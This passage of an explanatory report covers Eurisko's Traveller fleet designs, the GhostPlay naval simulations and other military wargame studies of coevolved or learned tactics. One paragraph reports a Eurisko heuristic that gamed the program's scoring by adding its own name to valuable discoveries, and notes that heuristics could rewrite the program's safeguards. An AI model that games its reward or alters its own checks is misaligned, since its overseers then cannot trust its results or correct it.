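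Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that the program simulated about 10,000 battles. Lenat reports that each battle took 2 to 30 minutes, and that the fleet work had used 1,300 hours of computer time when he wrote his paper. If Johnson's number is right, the average battle took less than eight minutes.

### How close was this to self-play?

Eurisko did not need records of human games. Each new fleet had to beat the previous one and a few randomly chosen ancestors, so the opponents improved as the designs did. This is close to self-play with a small opponent pool.

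Eurisko handled circles differently from the later methods. If fleet A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, it kept the design rules behind all three but lowered their worth, then tried a very different fleet. It did not calculate how often to use each of the three. With Attack, Guard and Light, it would have looked for a fourth design, and might have found the blended fleet that never loses to the other three. This approach suited a tournament in which Lenat had to enter a single fleet.

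Eurisko made distinct changes to a design and recorded its conclusions as rules that a person could read, correct and reuse, but somebody had to supply the concepts by hand. A neural network learns very differently, through many small adjustments whose combined result is hard to read. Of the methods described earlier, Eurisko most resembles those in which a language model rewrites competing programs, because they also replace most random changes with informed ones.

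### Ninety-six ships against twenty

A Traveller magazine published the 1981 fleet. *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, a post by collins355 on a players' forum, reproduces the list, and others on the forum have worked out what most of the ships were for.

| Class | Number | Tons per ship | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | Slow, heavily armoured missile ship |
| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | Tanker, probably there to meet a refuelling requirement |
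| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | Carries a large gun that can destroy armoured ships |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | Hunts small, agile ships |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | Small, agile and very hard to hit |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | Fighter with an unclear purpose |

The 75 Eurisko-class ships account for about 80% of the fleet's listed cost. Each has a listed price of 13 billion credits and a cheap hull made from a hollowed-out asteroid. Most opponents had about 20 agile ships with light armour, so each of those ships cost around 50 billion credits.

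The first battle went as follows:

| Rounds of fire | Eurisko's ships left | Opponent's ships left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 20 |
| 1 | 81 | 15 |
| 2 | 70 | 11 |
| 4 | 46 | 1 |

Eurisko's fleet destroyed the last enemy ship in the fifth round. It had lost 50 ships to destroy the first 19, but from the start it lost a smaller share of its fleet than the opponent did. In the first round, it lost 16% of its ships and the opponent lost 25%. The game's combat rules favoured many cheap ships in this way.

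The second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing. The next opponents gave up in the first or second round of fire, and the finalist surrendered before the battle began. Only the first battle seems to have been fought to the end, so the tournament tested the fleet less thoroughly than six straight wins suggest.

The fleet also exploited oddities in the rules. Most of the main ships carried a single laser, only to absorb damage. One player in Munn, Clark and colleagues' *HG Starships*, a discussion from 1995, explains that the defender could choose which weapon a hit destroyed, so a useless weapon worked as armour. Under another rule, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the first such hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

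Lenat described these discoveries as loopholes and thought few of them applied to real naval design. He saw the lack of realism as an advantage for the program, because human players tended to design fleets that would make sense in a real war and left much of what the rules allowed unexplored.

### The ship that nobody could hit

The program found the idea for the Wasp by accident. In one simulated battle, an otherwise terrible fleet included a tiny ship with no armour and extreme agility. The enemy destroyed every other ship, but round after round it could not hit this "lifeboat", so it could never complete its victory. Eurisko then adopted a rule that every fleet should include such a ship.

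A more general heuristic then led Eurisko to search for something that could destroy a lifeboat, in case an opponent brought one. It designed the Queller, a ship with very slow engines, the largest possible targeting computer and one huge particle accelerator. Players usually ignored the accelerator because it did little damage to heavy armour, but it was easy to aim. A Queller would not survive long against normally armed ships, so it was useful only against lifeboats.

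This was a small arms race inside the program, and the Queller had much the same role as an exploiter in AlphaStar's league. A fleet can include both specialists, so Eurisko combined them in one design, and the variety was within a single fleet rather than across separate strategies.

The specialists stayed out of the fighting until the final, where the opponent also had slow, heavily armoured ships with few large weapons. Lenat explained to him that if Eurisko began to lose, it would leave only the fast ship in the battle line, withdraw the others for repairs, and then effectively start the battle again. It could repeat this until it was winning. The opponent had no lifeboats and nothing that could hit one, so he surrendered.

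Without that threat, the result would have been hard to predict. A player in the forum thread *CT Only* estimates that two opposing fleets of Eurisko-class ships would be repairing damage as fast as they inflicted it after about 65 rounds. The battle would then depend on the four Cisors, whose guns could destroy armoured ships. Pete, in the same thread, argues that the referee should have ruled out the lifeboat tactic and made the finalists fight, and thinks Lenat might still have won.

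### New rules and the opposite fleet

The organisers changed the rules for 1982. They banned repairs during a battle, which made the unhittable ship almost useless. They also moved the game from technology level 12 to 13, a change already planned in the rulebook. According to players in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, this made engine power, and therefore agility, much cheaper.

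Lenat told Johnson that the final rules came out only a week or so before the tournament. In the first year, that would not have been enough time for the program to find a winning fleet, but most of Eurisko's general heuristics still applied. The "nearly extreme" heuristic, for example, quickly led to a ship with almost no defences, which filled a key role in the new fleet.

Most of the 1982 fleet was very fast and had no armour, the reverse of the 1981 fleet. It still had no large weapons, even though the new rules had made them much cheaper. It won the tournament, and the last opponent again resigned without firing a shot. Nobody seems to have found a list of its ships, so Lenat's short description is the main evidence of what the fleet contained.

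The organisers then said they would end the tournaments if Lenat entered and won in 1983, and he stayed away.

Changes to the rules caused the shift from armour to speed, since the program and its general heuristics were largely the same in both years. The search ended with one fleet under each set of rules. The 1981 runner-up, who had no known connection with Eurisko, had settled on a similar design but without the specialist ships. This suggests that the 1981 rules themselves strongly favoured numerous, heavily armoured ships.

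But that doesn't prove the fleet was unbeatable or that the game had a single best strategy. Players in the *CT Only* thread think a different mix of ships could have beaten it, and one of them argues that fighters and light frigates beat heavier cruisers at that technology level. Others disagree, and none of them has tested the claim with a large number of simulated battles.

### Lenat's share of the credit

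Lenat let Eurisko run overnight on one or more computers and went through the results in the morning. He deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and raised the worth of those he liked. He credited the 1981 win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko, and wrote that neither could have won without the other.

By Lenat's account, the program produced all the unusual designs and recognised the importance of most of them. He saw the importance of the rest, and caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of computer time. The percentages are only his impression. He did not test how far the program would get without supervision.

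The program needed some supervision. Eurisko wrote one heuristic whose worth quickly rose to 999, almost the maximum. Lenat found that it looked for valuable new discoveries and added its own name to the list of discoverers. This exploited a loophole in Eurisko's scoring, much as the fleets exploited loopholes in Traveller's rules. The heuristics could change the program's own code, including any safeguard Lenat added, so he moved a small part of that code out of their reach.

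Another heuristic was to treat all machine-made heuristics as terrible and delete them. Eurisko happened to delete that heuristic among the first, which solved the problem.

### How strong is the evidence?

The fleet is well documented. The *Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society* printed it after the tournament, but according to Munn and colleagues, the journal did not mention that a computer had helped design the fleet. Almost all the evidence for what the program did comes from Lenat, in his paper and his interview with Johnson.

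Some players think the fleet should not have been allowed to compete because its ships relied on disposable fuel tanks to make the required interstellar jump. But the rules permitted these tanks until 1983 and did not require ships to be able to return, so the objection is about the spirit of the game. Many players apparently wanted fleets that would be believable in a long campaign, whereas Lenat wanted to win one tournament. His victories are therefore weaker evidence of Eurisko's ability than they would be if everyone had been searching for loopholes.

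A more serious doubt is whether the heuristics mattered. Anyone who could simulate thousands of battles had a great advantage over people using paper and calculators, and a much simpler program might have found the same fleet. In *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, one player calls the computation "fairly trivial", and another replies that other competitors would have done it if it were.

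Running the same simulator with purely random changes would show how much Eurisko's heuristics contributed to the fleet designs. Lenat reports such a comparison for another of Eurisko's tasks, the simulated evolution of animals, in which random mutation made almost no progress and heuristics made rapid progress. He reports none for the fleets. The runner-up's design is a reason for caution about crediting the heuristics, since it shows that Eurisko was not the only route to the main idea.

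For decades nobody could check, because Lenat never released the program and said he had not kept a copy. After his death in 2023, his password-protected files in an archive of Stanford's old computer system became public. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding Eurisko there, along with files related to Traveller. Another programmer, seveno4, has published *EURISKO*, a version that runs on modern computers with a revived form of the original programming language.

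Nobody appears to have published a replication of either fleet, which would take more than running Eurisko. A Traveller player reports in *eurisko lives* that the people working on the code promised to release the Traveller part later. Independent attempts have not got far. One player in the *CT Only* thread wrote most of a battle simulator but never finished a round of combat, and another gave the task to a team of students, who found it too difficult. When atpollard asked in *Looking for High Guard Combat Software* for a program that could fight these battles, other players could suggest only Eurisko.

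## What did agents learn in the German GhostPlay naval simulations?

In GhostPlay, a German military research project, people choose the ships and weapons, and software agents learn how to fight with them. Eurisko, by contrast, designed fleets for battles that needed few decisions. The agents in GhostPlay's naval simulations learned to coordinate and to attack early, but they did so against opponents that used their own weapons poorly.

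### Who takes part and who pays

The Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, launched GhostPlay in 2021 through dtec.bw, its research centre for digital technology. The European Union funds the centre through its NextGenerationEU programme. The first phase covered land and air combat. In *Erfolg braucht Taktik* ("Success needs tactics"), Borchert, Brandlhuber and Schaal describe that work and a proposed extension to the sea for 2025 and 2026.

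The extension, GhostPlay@SEA, has seven members. Rozouvan, in *Atlas Elektronik takes lead on GhostPlay@SEA naval simulation project*, lists what each contributes:

| Member | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Atlas Elektronik (leader) | Sensors, weapons and uncrewed systems; help with the simulations |
| 21strategies | The AI software that makes decisions |
| Hensoldt | Sensor models |
| Rheinmetall Electronics | Knowledge of naval weapons, drones and ammunition |
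| Borchert Consulting & Research | Conflict analysis and scenarios |
| Helmut Schmidt University | Research to keep the scenarios realistic |
| A NATO centre for operations in confined and shallow waters | Operational requirements and scenarios |

Most of these members are companies that could profit if navies adopted the technology. The three people who wrote the main naval study all have ties to such companies. Christian Brandlhuber is chief technology officer of 21strategies, and one of the consulting firms bears Heiko Borchert's name. Mönch's *thyssenkrupp Marine Systems’ marine electronics division ATLAS ELEKTRONIK leads innovative GhostPlay@SEA project* quotes Jeronimo Dzaack as co-head of Future Tech and announces plans to transfer the learned tactics to real hardware. Their results may still be right, but nobody outside the consortium appears to have repeated the simulations.

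### Training by counterplay

In a conventional combat simulation, analysts script the enemy's behaviour. Borchert and colleagues object that scripts take so much work that analysts write few of them, and that the results apply only to enemy behaviour somebody anticipated. GhostPlay instead trains both sides, red and blue, by reinforcement learning. *Are You REDy?*, an article funded by dtec.bw, calls the method counterplay. Whenever one side develops a successful policy, the other learns to counter it.

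The two sides take turns in the same best-response loop. Each drone or vessel has its own agent, so agents on the same side must learn to work together as well as to beat the enemy.

The article's stated goal is policies that nobody can exploit. Training the two sides in turn doesn't guarantee this, because they can cycle through the same strategies, as the fleet commanders did. The article describes training against increasingly difficult adversaries but doesn't mention saved opponents or an equilibrium mixture.

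It also gives success rates from a study for the German army, in which small drones attacked short-range air defences. Drones on conventional flight paths succeeded in about one mission in ten. A swarm that flew low and slowly against a modern automated gun system succeeded in four missions out of ten, and in eight out of ten once its drones learned to divide the work. In an earlier account of the same study, Borchert and colleagues report that a self-coordinating swarm of 12 to 16 drones was more likely to succeed than an uncoordinated swarm of 100.

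In one scenario, the target was a radar on a mast about 40 metres high. Drones approaching from below couldn't build up enough energy to set off their charges, and drones approaching from above were easy targets. The drones learned to call in heavier missiles to destroy the radar first. This variety is within one force, like the specialist ships in Eurisko's 1981 fleet, and doesn't mean the agents found several competing strategies.

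The rates also describe only one stage of the contest. An air defence trained against the coordinated swarm might bring the eight-in-ten rate back down.

### A frigate, a tanker and fast attack craft

Borchert, Brandlhuber and Dzaack (2025), in *Thinking before sinking*, applied the approach to naval combat. A blue frigate escorts a tanker while red fast attack craft, which are small, quick warships, try to get past the frigate to the tanker. Livsey (2025), in a review also titled *Thinking Before Sinking* on the *Naval Review* website, describes the forces in more detail. The attack craft carry a variety of weapons, including missiles with a range of 150 miles. The frigate has one 76 mm gun and either two or four short-range guns of the kind ships normally use as a last defence against missiles.

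An agent controls each vessel, deciding where to steer and when to open fire, and the agents learn from one run to the next. Livsey reports that both sides' tactics improved, so blue was not practising against a fixed script.

The team set up the red agents so that they didn't all chase the target in a bunch, which is a common fault. Spreading out helps against a ship with only a few guns, because the ship has more trouble dealing with attackers from several directions at once.

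Monroy (2026), in *First test*, reports that Blue learned to identify armed speedboats as the greatest danger and destroy them before other targets. The order affects how many hits a ship takes. Suppose a frigate can destroy one boat a minute and faces two boats, one that scores three hits a minute and another that scores one. If it destroys the more dangerous boat first, it takes four hits in the first minute and one in the second, for a total of five. In the opposite order, it takes seven.

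The agents also stopped using ineffective weapons. These may have included the frigate's 76 mm gun, which Livsey describes as apparently ineffective. Eurisko had done much the same with energy guns. Navies fit 76 mm guns partly to deal with small boats, so the gun's apparent ineffectiveness may reflect how the simulator models it more than real tactics. An agent that gives up a weapon early may also never learn to use it against a later opponent.

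According to Monroy, blue often failed when it only defended, while an early, coordinated attack on the threats greatly increased its success rate. He gives no percentages. An advantage from attacking early is plausible, because the frigate can disable boats before they fire, but its size depends heavily on what red does in the meantime.

### A naval critic's objections

Livsey thinks red played badly. The attack craft headed for the tanker with little regard for the best range of their weapons. One carrying the 150-mile missiles came so close that the frigate's short-range guns destroyed it. He writes that, judging by the study's diagrams, most of the runs would have earned a student warfare officer a failing grade in the Royal Navy's training simulators.

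The frigate seems to have had neither long-range anti-ship missiles nor missiles to defend itself. Livsey argues that competent red tactics would therefore have guaranteed its defeat. In terms of the salvo model, the frigate could intercept very little and could not hit back at long range, so red only had to stay at a distance and fire together to win.

These two objections weaken the case for early attack. The frigate could attack the boats early with short-range guns only because the boats came to it. If the red boats had kept their distance, the frigate would have had nothing within range to attack.

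It is less clear why red failed to discover this. The reward may have been the cause. For example, if agents are rewarded for getting close to the tanker, they will learn to rush it even when they could sink it from far away. Red may also have had too little training, or a rush may have won often enough that red didn't need better tactics. Livsey suggests adjusting the rewards, improving the models and running a few million more simulations.

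He also found the rules of engagement unclear. The agents seemed to decide for themselves when to open fire, and gained an advantage by firing first. A real commander escorting a tanker often can't do that, because attacking boats that have not yet shown hostile intent could start a war. If the score counts only ships, it leaves out the serious political consequences of such a tactic.

He also criticizes the researchers' knowledge of naval warfare. They assumed that short-range weapons get guidance only from their own sensors, and they treated the use of another unit's targeting information as a recent development, though navies had demonstrated it decades earlier. He recommends adding a warfare officer or weapons engineer to the team and reading Wayne Hughes, whose salvo model is well suited to checking a simulation like this one.

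Even so, Livsey takes the study seriously. The agents were clearly worse than people, but they did something roughly comparable, and he expects more computing power and better models to make much more possible. He also approves of starting with a fairly coarse simulation. A detailed one can contain more accidental quirks for agents to exploit, as Eurisko exploited the rules on crew size.

This is a good defence of the method, but it applies to some of the results more than others. More training could teach red to use its missiles at the right range, but it could not give the frigate missiles or determine when blue is allowed to shoot, because the designers decide those things before training starts.

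### The results of November 2026

21strategies, the university and the industrial partners presented newer work in Berlin on 5 November 2026. hartpunkt's *Forschungsprojekt GhostPlay zeigt Vorteile bei KI-gestützter Taktikentwicklung* (2026) describes the event as a demonstration of the technology's benefits and potential.

The new scenarios combined crewed systems with uncrewed boats, reconnaissance drones and drones that destroy themselves on impact. The partners varied equipment and weapons over more than 5,000 runs, according to Monroy, and the AI opponent could adapt its behaviour. Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers* (2026) reports that the outcome depended less on the number or quality of individual platforms than on how well their capabilities worked together.

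Suppose a ship has eight long-range missiles but can find only three targets with its own radar. More or better missiles would not help, but a drone that finds three more targets would double the number of useful shots. The basic salvo model omits the effect of finding targets because it assumes that both fleets are in range and that the shots are well aimed.

However, the comparison depends on how much the partners changed each factor. If they varied a force from eight boats to ten, but its coordination from none to complete sharing of information, coordination would inevitably look more important. The finding also repeats what members of the consortium had already concluded from the drone study on land, using the same general approach. The finding is particularly convenient for 21strategies, which supplies the decision-making software, and perhaps less so for partners that sell drones and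 ammunition.

Five thousand runs is also a modest number for so many possible combinations. If four features had three versions each, there would be 81 combinations, with about 62 runs for each. A success rate near 50% would then be uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. Averages over many combinations would be much more precise, so the runs are better suited to supporting a general statement about integration than to identifying the best force. The study on land used more than 1.2 million runs.

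Defense.info also reports that tactics from large language models usually lost to those from specialised agents. This would be unsurprising if the language models had to write their plans without practising in the simulator. Li and colleagues had more success with a language model than with reinforcement learning in maritime capture the flag, but their model received test results and could revise its work many times. The amount of feedback may therefore matter more than the type of AI.

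A tactic that usually loses can still be valuable in a population, as the Light fleet is among the three. To find out whether the language models contributed such a tactic, one would have to look for specialised agents that lost only to those models.

In Berlin, the partners said that a first test had taken place off the Danish coast, but Monroy could not establish which technology it involved. They also didn't explain which decisions the AI should make and which they would leave to people. The simulations need accurate data on enemy equipment. Germany and Ukraine have signed a declaration of intent to exchange defence data, but as far as Monroy's newspaper could establish, no virtual battlefield information had yet reached Germany.

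### Several strategies or one improving line?

The reported tactics look more like one strategy improving than several rival strategies. Blue moved from passive defence to early attack, prioritised its targets better and stopped using poor weapons. The clearest sign of strategic diversity would be two blue policies that each beat a red policy the other loses to, but none of the accounts describes such a pair.

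Defensive play "often" failed, so it must sometimes have worked. That could have been luck, or staying close to the tanker could have been the right response to some red tactics.

The invented numbers in the table illustrate how much could depend on the missing missiles. Each is the percentage of battles in which the tanker gets through.

| | Red rushes in | Red fires from long range | Red fires from long range, but the frigate has defensive missiles |
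|---|---|---|---|
| **Frigate stays close** | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| **Frigate attacks early** | 80 | 10 | 40 |

Without defensive missiles, only the first two columns matter. Attacking early is never worse than staying close, so blue has one best tactic. If red only ever rushes in, blue's success rate climbs from 30% to 80%, but it would fall to 10% against a red side that learned to fire from long range.

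Now suppose the frigate has defensive missiles that make no difference against a rush. The first and third columns apply. A frigate that leaves the tanker to attack can't protect it as well from missiles, so staying close is better against long-range fire, while attacking early is still better against a rush. Each side's best choice now depends on the other's, and these best choices form a cycle. At equilibrium, blue attacks early 43% of the time and the tanker gets through in 51% of battles. Blue keeps using both tactics, although the training method hasn't changed.

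The 2026 runs varied the equipment, so different forces may well have produced different tactics. That alone would not show strategic diversity within a single game, because each set of equipment creates a separate game, as in the 1981 and 1982 Traveller tournaments. A better test would be to fix the equipment, save red and blue policies from several independent training runs, and play every red policy against every blue one.

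## What have other naval and military wargame simulators shown?

In 2009, researchers from New Zealand, Singapore, the United States and Germany simulated a scenario closely resembling GhostPlay's frigate and tanker, in which a frigate guarded a troop carrier against small attack boats. They evolved each side's tactics in turn and recorded the result after every turn. Many other military studies have trained only one side, against a script or a fixed patrol, and their agents often did well until the opponent did something new.

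### A frigate against seven attack boats

The 2009 team used MANA, a simulator from New Zealand's Defence Technology Agency. Each vessel in MANA is a simple agent with a few numerical settings, such as how strongly it moves towards enemies or keeps close to friends. An evolutionary algorithm searches for good settings by testing a batch, keeping the best ones, and combining and slightly changing them to make the next batch.

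In *Team 1*, Lauren, Silwood and colleagues (2009) gave red seven fast boats. Four carried rocket-propelled grenades with a range of 100 metres, and three were suicide boats that had to reach the target. Blue had the frigate, the lightly armed carrier and two small scouting boats. More than 30 neutral ships made red's boats hard to identify, and blue could open fire only when a red boat came within 500 metres.

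That rule leaves the frigate little time to shoot. A boat doing 35 knots crosses the 400 metres between the two ranges in about 22 seconds. If the carrier flees directly away from the boat at 28 knots, the boat needs about 111 seconds to close the same gap, so the frigate has five times as long to shoot.

Red chose where each boat started and one point it would pass through. Blue chose how aggressively the frigate pursued the boats, how closely it stayed with the carrier, and how far the scouts spread out. The two sides took turns for five rounds, each searching for tactics to counter the other's.

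The researchers also tried two variations. In one, four boats came from the north and three from the south. In the other, the frigate lost its main gun and its close-range defensive gun. The table gives the share of battles in which red hit the carrier, first after blue's turn and then after red's.

| Round | Attack from one side | Attack from two sides | Weakened frigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0%, then 95% | 10%, then 90% | 80%, then 100% |
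| 2 | 0%, then 85% | 35%, then 100% | 85%, then 100% |
| 3 | 0%, then 35% | 5%, then 100% | 85%, then 100% |
| 4 | 0%, then 35% | 10%, then 100% | 90%, then 100% |
| 5 | 0%, then 40% | 20%, then 100% | 95%, then 100% |

Lauren and colleagues call the first two outcomes cyclic because the advantage passes back and forth. But the figures can't show whether either side returned to tactics it had already tried. Each side could have improved steadily and still done better whenever it moved last.

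The gap between the two figures in each cell is more informative, because it shows how much a side gains from knowing the other's plan. With a weakened frigate, the gap is only 5 to 20 points. Red usually wins even when blue knows its plan, so neither side has much reason to vary its tactics. When the boats attack from two sides, the gap is 65 to 95 points, and a side that always used the same tactic would do very badly against an opponent who noticed. When the boats attack from one side, blue found a complete counter to each of red's tactics, but a red commander who chose among them at random might still have hit the carrier in some battles.

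The tactics were sensible. The frigate learned to trail behind the fleeing carrier, which gave it room to separate the boats and destroy them one at a time. Red responded by sending all its boats in at once, or in waves. In the two-sided attack, the larger group drew the frigate north while the other boats went around it to the unprotected carrier.

These results come from a small search. The whole experiment took about 28,000 battles, with 20 for each candidate tactic, so each side could try only about 140 candidates per turn. That is few for Red, which had 14 numbers to set. Scores from 20 battles also depend heavily on luck. A tactic with a true success rate of 20% will score 35% or more in about one in twelve sets of 20 battles. If the reported figures come from the same battles used to pick the winning tactics, they overstate the success of whichever side had just moved.

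A full payoff matrix, with all five of blue's tactics against all five of red's, would have shown whether the tactics beat one another in a circle. It would have taken only another 500 battles, less than 2% of the total.

Evolving the two sides in turn doesn't always produce such large swings. An earlier MANA study, *Investigating the Dynamics of Competition* (McDonald and Upton, 2005), simulated a land battle between dispersed US Marine units and a conventional force. Each side evolved four settings, and each candidate fought the best opponent found so far. The best results hardly changed over six turns. Blue always preferred large groups, and red always tried to avoid contact.

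One of red's settings, the maximum distance between its groups, did vary widely, from about 4 to 71 kilometres. It had little effect on the score, so this variety in behaviour made little strategic difference. McDonald and Upton suggest that both sides had found robust tactics, or that the eight settings had too little influence on the battle for either side to find a strong reply.

### Searching for holes in a fixed patrol

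In automated red teaming, a program searches for attacks that defeat a given defence. The simplest version changes only the attacker's tactics, which reduces the computation needed but can produce plans that work only against that defence.

Decraene, Chandramohan and colleagues (2010), in *Evolvable Simulations Applied to Automated Red Teaming*, applied this version to an anchorage, again in MANA. Seven blue vessels patrol fixed routes to protect ten merchant ships, while five red boats try to attack the ships and escape. The program chose each red boat's path, with one to five intermediate turning points, and set how aggressive the boats were, how closely they stayed together and how firmly they kept to their routes. It kept the plans with the best trade-offs between destroying merchant ships and losing few boats.

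Decraene and colleagues expected elaborate routes, with some boats distracting the patrols while others attacked. Six runs, each testing 20,000 plans, produced 139 best plans, and 137 of them used a single turning point. They suspected that the anchorage was too small for more complicated routes to help, so they enlarged it, added ten merchant ships, made the patrols faster and their routes longer, and left red with one boat. This time 43 of the 46 best plans used two or more turning points. With one five-point route, the boat destroyed about nine ships on average and survived 80% of the time by finding gaps between the patrols.

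An earlier study of the same anchorage found that three turning points worked best. Decraene and colleagues attributed this to a possible flaw in the set-up: the simulation ended before the boats could reach a fourth.

The 46 plans in the second experiment differ in how much risk the boat accepts for each ship it destroys, so they are not rival strategies. They all face the same patrols, and new patrol routes might defeat every one.

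In *Analysis of Key Installation Protection using Computerized Red Teaming* (2011), Ranjeet, Hingston and colleagues also let the defender respond. In their MANA scenario, three patrol boats guard a coastline where unarmed red boats try to land. The evolved tactics depended on the number of red boats. Two boats went around the edges of the patrol area, while groups of three used one as a decoy. Groups of four or five combined these tactics. At least one red boat reached the shore in 95% to 98% of battles.

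The algorithm then adjusted blue's settings against the evolved two-boat attack, and red's success rate fell from 95% to 32%. Speed probably explains part of both results. The simulation had no penalty for speed, so every evolved red force moved at the maximum of 100, while the original patrol boats chased at 80. Once the algorithm could change blue's settings, blue also chased at 100.

Ranjeet and colleagues warn that other kinds of attack might defeat the new defence, because it was tuned against only one. *Red teaming with coevolution*, by Hingston and Preuss, addresses this problem with an algorithm that evolves strong strategies together with dangerous counter-strategies. The counter-strategies serve much the same purpose as the exploiters in AlphaStar's league.

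### Agents that had only met a script

Reinforcement learning has the same weakness when the training opponent never changes. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School train agents in Atlatl, a small land-combat simulator in which units move and fight on a board of hexagons. In *Using Convolution Neural Networks to Develop Robust Combat Behaviors Through Reinforcement Learning*, Cannon and Goericke (2021) began with scripted opponents and battles of two units against one.

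A single agent could learn several plans. When the researchers moved a valuable city among five positions, all five agents they trained learned the best plan for four of the positions. On the fifth, four agents settled too early on going straight to the city, which earned 384 points. Destroying the enemy first would have earned at least 436. Agents also behaved in three distinct ways depending on whether the city was worth 0, 20 or 60 points.

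Cannon and Goericke then tried to train two agents against each other. Blue had two units, red had one, and a barrier with two gaps separated them. Blue trained first, against a script that only shot back, and learned to destroy the red unit from rough ground nearby. The researchers then trained a red agent against this blue agent. Red moved to places where the script had never gone, and blue responded with moves that looked random.

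Training blue against a red unit that moved at random helped somewhat. Blue learned to head for the city, take the rough ground or hold back, depending on where red was. But it still often failed to return fire. One of the three red agents trained against this blue learned to attack the blue unit in the city and usually won, even though red was outnumbered and the city gave blue a defensive advantage. The attack worked because blue often didn't shoot back, and would probably have failed against a side that did.

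In the final attempt, two red agents always moved south whatever blue did, and Cannon and Goericke suspect an error in their code. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well training in turns could work in Atlatl. They recommend trying more varied scripts and a league next.

Battle size doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. In a separate test with twelve blue units against six red ones, agents learned to advance together and keep their artillery at the back. One agent destroyed all the red units and took the city. But every game began from the same positions, so the agents met few unfamiliar situations.

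*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Unmanned Surface Vehicle Hunting Missions* (Leskinen, 2026), a thesis at Aalto University in Finland, found a similar weakness. Leskinen trained a swarm of uncrewed boats to find and destroy a warship that could shoot at them and jam their signals. The warship didn't learn, and it didn't move during training.

| Test | Swarm's success rate |
|---|---|
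| Stationary warship | 88% |
| With jamming | 78% |
| Moving warship | 5% |

A warship could survive 95% of the time by moving, so the swarm was easy to exploit. Most failures against the stationary ship happened because the boats had not learned to search well. A controller with handwritten rules succeeded every time, but it knew exactly where the warship was. Its perfect score is therefore a benchmark for the swarm, and only weak evidence about whether rules are better than learning.

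The boats learned to dodge, but Leskinen found no new tactics. A swarm attacking a stationary target has little need for new tactics, because an approach that works once will keep working. If the warship had also learned, it would probably have started to move, and the swarm would have had to search for it and intercept it.

### Larger boards and layers of command

Black (2024), in *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, tried to make Atlatl agents work in larger battles. Their opponent was a script called Pass-Agg, which attacks when its side is at least as strong as the enemy and otherwise moves towards the nearest city.

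Each learning agent received a detailed view of the nearby hexagons and a compressed summary of the rest. With limited training, these agents scored higher than the script on boards of up to 6 by 6 hexagons, but lower on larger ones.

Black then combined several scripted and learned behaviours in one program. For each decision, neural networks predicted the final score each behaviour would achieve, and the program used the behaviour with the highest prediction. This combination outperformed every individual behaviour. A larger set worked better than a smaller one, even when its behaviours were worse on average. Like the Light fleet, a behaviour with a poor average can still be the best choice in some cases. Here those cases were different board positions rather than different opponents, because the opponent always used the same script.

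Adding one level of command also helped. A learned manager assigned each unit an area to head for, and scripts handled the movement and firing. On 10-by-10 boards, this combination worked better than either scripts or learning alone, but training reused the same ten starting set-ups. When every game had a new set-up, Black could not train a manager that beat the script.

In the full system, commanders directed managers, who directed individual units. It played on 20-by-20 boards, with 9 to 27 units a side and a new set-up in every game. The table shows average scores over 10,000 games for some of the versions Black tested. "Combination" means a set of behaviours from which the program chooses as described above. For scale, holding every city throughout a game is worth 1,920 points.

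| Commanders | Managers | Units | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Pass-Agg script | +94 |
| Script | Script | City-seeking script | −9 |
| Script | Script | Pass-Agg script | −152 |
| Script | Combination | Pass-Agg script | −278 |
| Script | Script | Combination | −921 |
| Combination | Combination | Combination | −949 |
| Learned | Learned | Learned | −1,670 |

The full hierarchy recovered none of the performance that learning had lost on larger boards. Even three levels of scripts did worse than the single script. Most of the loss seems to have come from the individual units. Compared with the version that scored −152 points, using a combination for the managers lowered the score by 126 points, while using one for the units lowered it by 769.

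Black suggests several causes. The lower levels faced situations that differed from those in their training, and a commander's poor decision could put its managers and units in even less familiar ones. The managers could choose among only 9 areas, compared with 49 in the earlier, successful version. Black had also tuned each part separately and did not retune the parts after joining them.

The board size, the variety of set-ups and the number of levels all increased together, so the experiment can't show which change hurt performance most. The successful twelve-unit battle in the 2021 thesis suggests that unfamiliar situations matter more than size itself. A large board with a new set-up in every game produces far more unfamiliar situations.

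### Capture the flag on real boats

Operating on real water also creates unfamiliar situations. *Evaluating Collaborative Autonomy in Opposed Environments using Maritime Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Beason, Novitzky and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in the autumn of 2023 in which teams of two uncrewed boats played capture the flag against each other. Taking the enemy's flag scored one point, and bringing it home scored two more. Boats could tag intruders on their own side of the field, and a tagged boat had to return to its base before it could continue.

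Some teams used reinforcement learning in Pyquaticus, a fast simulator designed to match the contest's rules and the boats' movement. Others wrote rules by hand, and their programs performed better.

Every boat on the water also had to run two safety programs. One brought the boat back slowly if it left the field, and the other stopped it if it came too close to another boat, so a learned policy did not always control its boat. Beason and colleagues want to connect Pyquaticus more closely to the boats' control software, improve the rewards used in training, and find better ways to carry policies over from simulation to reality.

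One handwritten strategy took advantage of a safety program. If an opponent tried to dodge, the boat forced it off the field, where the safety rules slowed it down, and then went for the opponent's flag. Eurisko's fleets had exploited Traveller's rules in much the same way.

The same strategy had a different response to each of four kinds of opponent. The boat waited up to about two minutes to see whether its opponent crossed the middle of the field, then tested how aggressive the opponent was. For example, the boat could draw an aggressive defender away from its flag by entering the defender's territory and retreating. This is a clear case of strategic variety in a military simulation or contest, although people wrote all four responses. A clever opponent might defeat the strategy by acting like a defender for the first two minutes.

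Another rule-based strategy improved during the first few days of the contest. In its first version, one boat attacked while the other circled the flag. In the last version, both boats attacked until an intruder appeared, then both returned to tag it. Being able to revise the program after watching it on the water may explain part of the advantage rule-based strategies had over policies trained in simulation.

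### Military players against an AI

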